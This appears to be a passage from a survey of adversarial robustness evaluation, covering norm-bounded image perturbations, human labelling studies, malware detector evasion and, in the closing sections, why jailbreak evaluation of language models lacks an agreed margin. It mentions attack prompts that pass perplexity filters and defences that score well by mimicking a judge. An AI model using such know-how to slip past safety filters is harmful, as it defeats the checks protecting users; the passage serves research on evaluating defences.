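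It is easier to produce the opposite failure, where a large perturbation barely changes how an image looks. A small rotation and shift leaves a CIFAR-10 photograph looking almost the same, but in two examples the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.8 and the ℓ∞ distance at least 0.87. These distances are far larger than any standard perturbation budget allows.

Perceptual metrics have similar problems. Sharif and colleagues tried SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images. Two portraits with different people's faces scored 0.95, while a portrait and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.87. A photograph of a horse and a slightly rotated copy scored 0.36.

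### Changes that alter the true class

The closest MNIST digits of different classes are 0.76 apart under ℓ∞, but the dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the images that people could read as digits. A change within a limit of 0.3 or 0.4 could therefore still turn one digit into another for a human reader. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes that leave the model's answer the same.

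Perturbations that change an image's true class are a problem for any norm that doesn't match human judgement. Suppose a perturbation of size 1 turns a 3 into a 5, and another of size 2 leaves it a 3. A model robust only up to size 0.9 may get the second image wrong. A model robust up to size 2 gets the second image right but must also classify the 5 as a 3. No choice of ε rules out both errors. A better distance measure would, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so a program could classify any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

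Forty people labeled altered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. Automatic changes of up to 0.3 succeeded for 21% of images, and changes of up to 0.4 for 37%. When one of the researchers edited the images by hand, the success rates at those limits were 26% and 88%.

One of the models was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any perturbation of up to 0.4. Its answers matched the human labels on 63% of the automatically altered images and on 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original answer even for images that now show a different digit. Adversarial training had a similar effect. Among the images that people had relabelled after automatic changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network's answers matched the new labels on 33%, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained for that limit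 matched none.

A larger distance to the boundary is not always better. If a perturbation changes the true class, a model that still predicts the original class is wrong, but the error raises its mean distance and the area under its robustness curve. So far this matters mainly for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues chose that dataset because it was the only one with models robust to large perturbations, and the perturbation limits they used are about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

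In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed images much more while keeping the model's answer the same. They tested ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of their method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with perturbation sizes of up to 80 on the 256-level brightness scale. At size 40, their sample images are already badly blurred. At size 80, the network they attacked still gave the original label to between 65% and 91% of the images, depending on the method, while three other networks did so for fewer than 5%.

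Unlike the altered digits, many of these images no longer show anything clearly, so a classifier that has to choose one of 1,000 classes has no right answer for them. The low figures for the other networks also suggest that the retained labels reflect peculiarities of one model. Nie and colleagues see a possible threat in false alarms and in impersonation, where an attacker wants the system to recognise something that isn't there. Neither score would detect this, since both measure only how easily an attacker can change the model's answer from right to wrong.

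### Attacked images that people also misread

Most researchers assume that perturbations within the 8/255 limit for CIFAR-10 are too small to change an image's class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on a model the team had trained, which now ranks first on RobustBench. Under AutoAttack, the model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 attacked images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, and for 39% of those, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong label.

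If people could recognize all the images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached a similar figure by training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting a formula to the results. They found that robust accuracy should level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing. Reaching that accuracy would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time.

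A robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is therefore probably not a sensible goal, because some of the "errors" would be correct descriptions of the altered image. The 90% figure is only a rough estimate of the limit. All three people belonged to the research team. They also misread more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the perturbations caused only part of the shortfall. The close match between the two estimates may be partly luck.

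Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from the benchmark. But the 727 images became invalid in an attack on one model, and an attack on another model might invalidate different ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones. The problem may therefore grow as models improve.

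For the minimum test, a perturbation of 8/255 is slightly too large for about 7% of CIFAR-10 images and acceptable for most of the others. An ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 0% still clearly fails. A difference of one or two points between the leading models is harder to interpret, because a few hundred of the remaining errors may not be real errors.

### Human studies since 2025

Some newer attacks have no norm limit. They shift an image's colours or redraw parts of it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Their developers often describe the results as imperceptible, which only people can confirm. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing this with human raters, collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 participants. It tested three colour-based and three diffusion-based attacks, and none produced imperceptible images. GPT-4o consistently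 flagged the images from only four of the six attacks, so it could serve as a first check but not replace human raters.

Other studies give people a fixed time to look. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) attacks shopping recommendations through product photographs. It showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of original and altered images for five seconds each, to match the time shoppers typically spend on a product. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) tests changes in lighting that disrupt face-swapping software. Participants saw each image for two seconds, then rated its visible flaws from 1 to 5. Both studies found the new attack less noticeable than the older ones.

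These results can't be converted into a common limit on perturbations. Someone comparing two pictures side by side may notice a change that nobody would notice in a single picture, and a longer look can reveal more. Gilmer and colleagues had raised this objection in 2018 and added that it matters whether the viewer has a reason to look for changes. The shopping study at least bases its viewing time on the situation in which the attack would happen.

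Researchers are still defining new norm problems. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) limits the average change per value to 4/255 and also gives each pixel its own limit, drawn at random around 12/255. Its attack's success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best comparable attack under the same rules. Random limits allow a fair comparison of search methods, but they don't describe any real attacker.

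### Counting bytes and features in malware

To be a real threat, a modified program file must still run and do what its author wants. Changing one byte can break it, while adding thousands of bytes to an unused part of the file may not affect how it runs. In the October 2025 keynote, Biggio described attacks that preserve the program's function and limit the number of added bytes. A few added bytes were enough to evade MalConv, a deep network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. Another attack minimises the detector's score plus a penalty for the size of the addition, which is the same trade-off between margin and size as in image attacks. It also got past some commercial antivirus products.

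For Android apps, the usual measure is the number of changed features, such as requested permissions. Evaluators fix the false alarm rate at 1% and plot the share of malware detected against this number, giving a robustness curve with a feature count in place of ε. The attacker wants to change few features, so a detector should not rely heavily on any single one. Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 4 and flags every app with a positive score. The attacker can bring the score to zero with one change if a single feature contributes all 4 points, but needs eight changes if eight features contribute half a point each. Biggio's group therefore trained a detector with a cap on its largest absolute weight, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights and the dual of the ℓ1 norm.

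Gilmer and colleagues doubt that real malware authors are limited to a small number of changes, since they can rewrite or encrypt most of a program without changing what it does. They accept that an imperfect detector can still be useful if the features it relies on are hard to alter. The number of changes is a reasonable measure of the attacker's work if every change takes about the same effort. If some changes take no effort and others break the program, it would be better to weight each change by its difficulty, but the difficulty depends on the attacker and may change over time.

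### Edits and fluency in text

In text, the simplest counterpart of a norm is the number of changed words. In an example from Biggio's keynote, three word edits lower a message's score on a linear spam filter from +6 to −1. The filter's weights show that a different pair of edits would have been enough.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Removing "not" from an instruction takes one edit and reverses it, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged. Researchers therefore also measure fluency, often by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. Some early automatic attacks on language models produced strings of odd characters that a perplexity filter could easily detect. Biggio reports that newer attack prompts can pass such filters without being longer than the originals. A fluency limit is realistic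 where a filter or a human reader checks the text, but it doesn't restrict what the text says.

An attack on a chatbot may have no original text to stay close to. Rando and colleagues explain that image attacks need a norm limit because the correct answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the model is right to answer "dog". A chatbot, by contrast, should never give dangerous instructions, whatever the prompt. Every prompt is therefore a possible attack, and its distance from a harmless starting point has no clear meaning.

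### Why language models have no agreed margin

For an image classifier, the wrong-class margin is just the difference between two logits. But a language model's logits score possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words, so no logit measures whether the whole reply will be harmful.

The model's probability for a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a reply has 200 tokens with a probability of 99% each, its total probability is only about 13%. Much of the remaining 87% may belong to replies that say the same thing in slightly different words. To calculate a margin between harmful and harmless replies, an evaluator would need a rule for sorting replies into the two groups and would then have to add up the probabilities in each group, which is impossible in practice because there are too many replies.

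No such rule is generally accepted. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people disagree about what is harmful, and that developers train their models to follow different policies. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models that weren't trained to avoid it. Other cases are borderline, such as a reply that agrees to a dangerous request but gives useless information.

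One substitute researchers use is the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to the request. They can calculate this exactly, but a reply that begins with agreement may contain nothing harmful. Another is to have a second language model judge the reply. Rando and colleagues note that many such tests count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. A defence that filters replies much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score, although it may fail wherever the judge does. A judge's score can serve as a margin within one test, but replacing the judge changes the score.

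Failed attacks are also harder to interpret. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues wrote that evaluators of language models cannot check their tests with unlimited attacks, because even those often failed without a lot of human effort. They recommend testing one type of harm at a time, on openly available models, with a success measure that others can reproduce. This would make results comparable, though each test would cover only a small part of what people mean by safety.

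Biggio ended the 2025 keynote with a similar contrast between norm-limited attacks and attacks on language models. Norm-limited attacks are toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation, but progress on them has been small after more than 20 years because reliable evaluation is difficult. Attacks on language models are more realistic but even harder to evaluate, because security is ill-defined without a clear definition of alignment. Biggio sees more hope for securing a model on its own where inputs have few dimensions and attackers have limited freedom. One example is a firewall that looks for malicious database commands in web requests. Training it against altered attacks raised its robustness from 40% to more than 90%.
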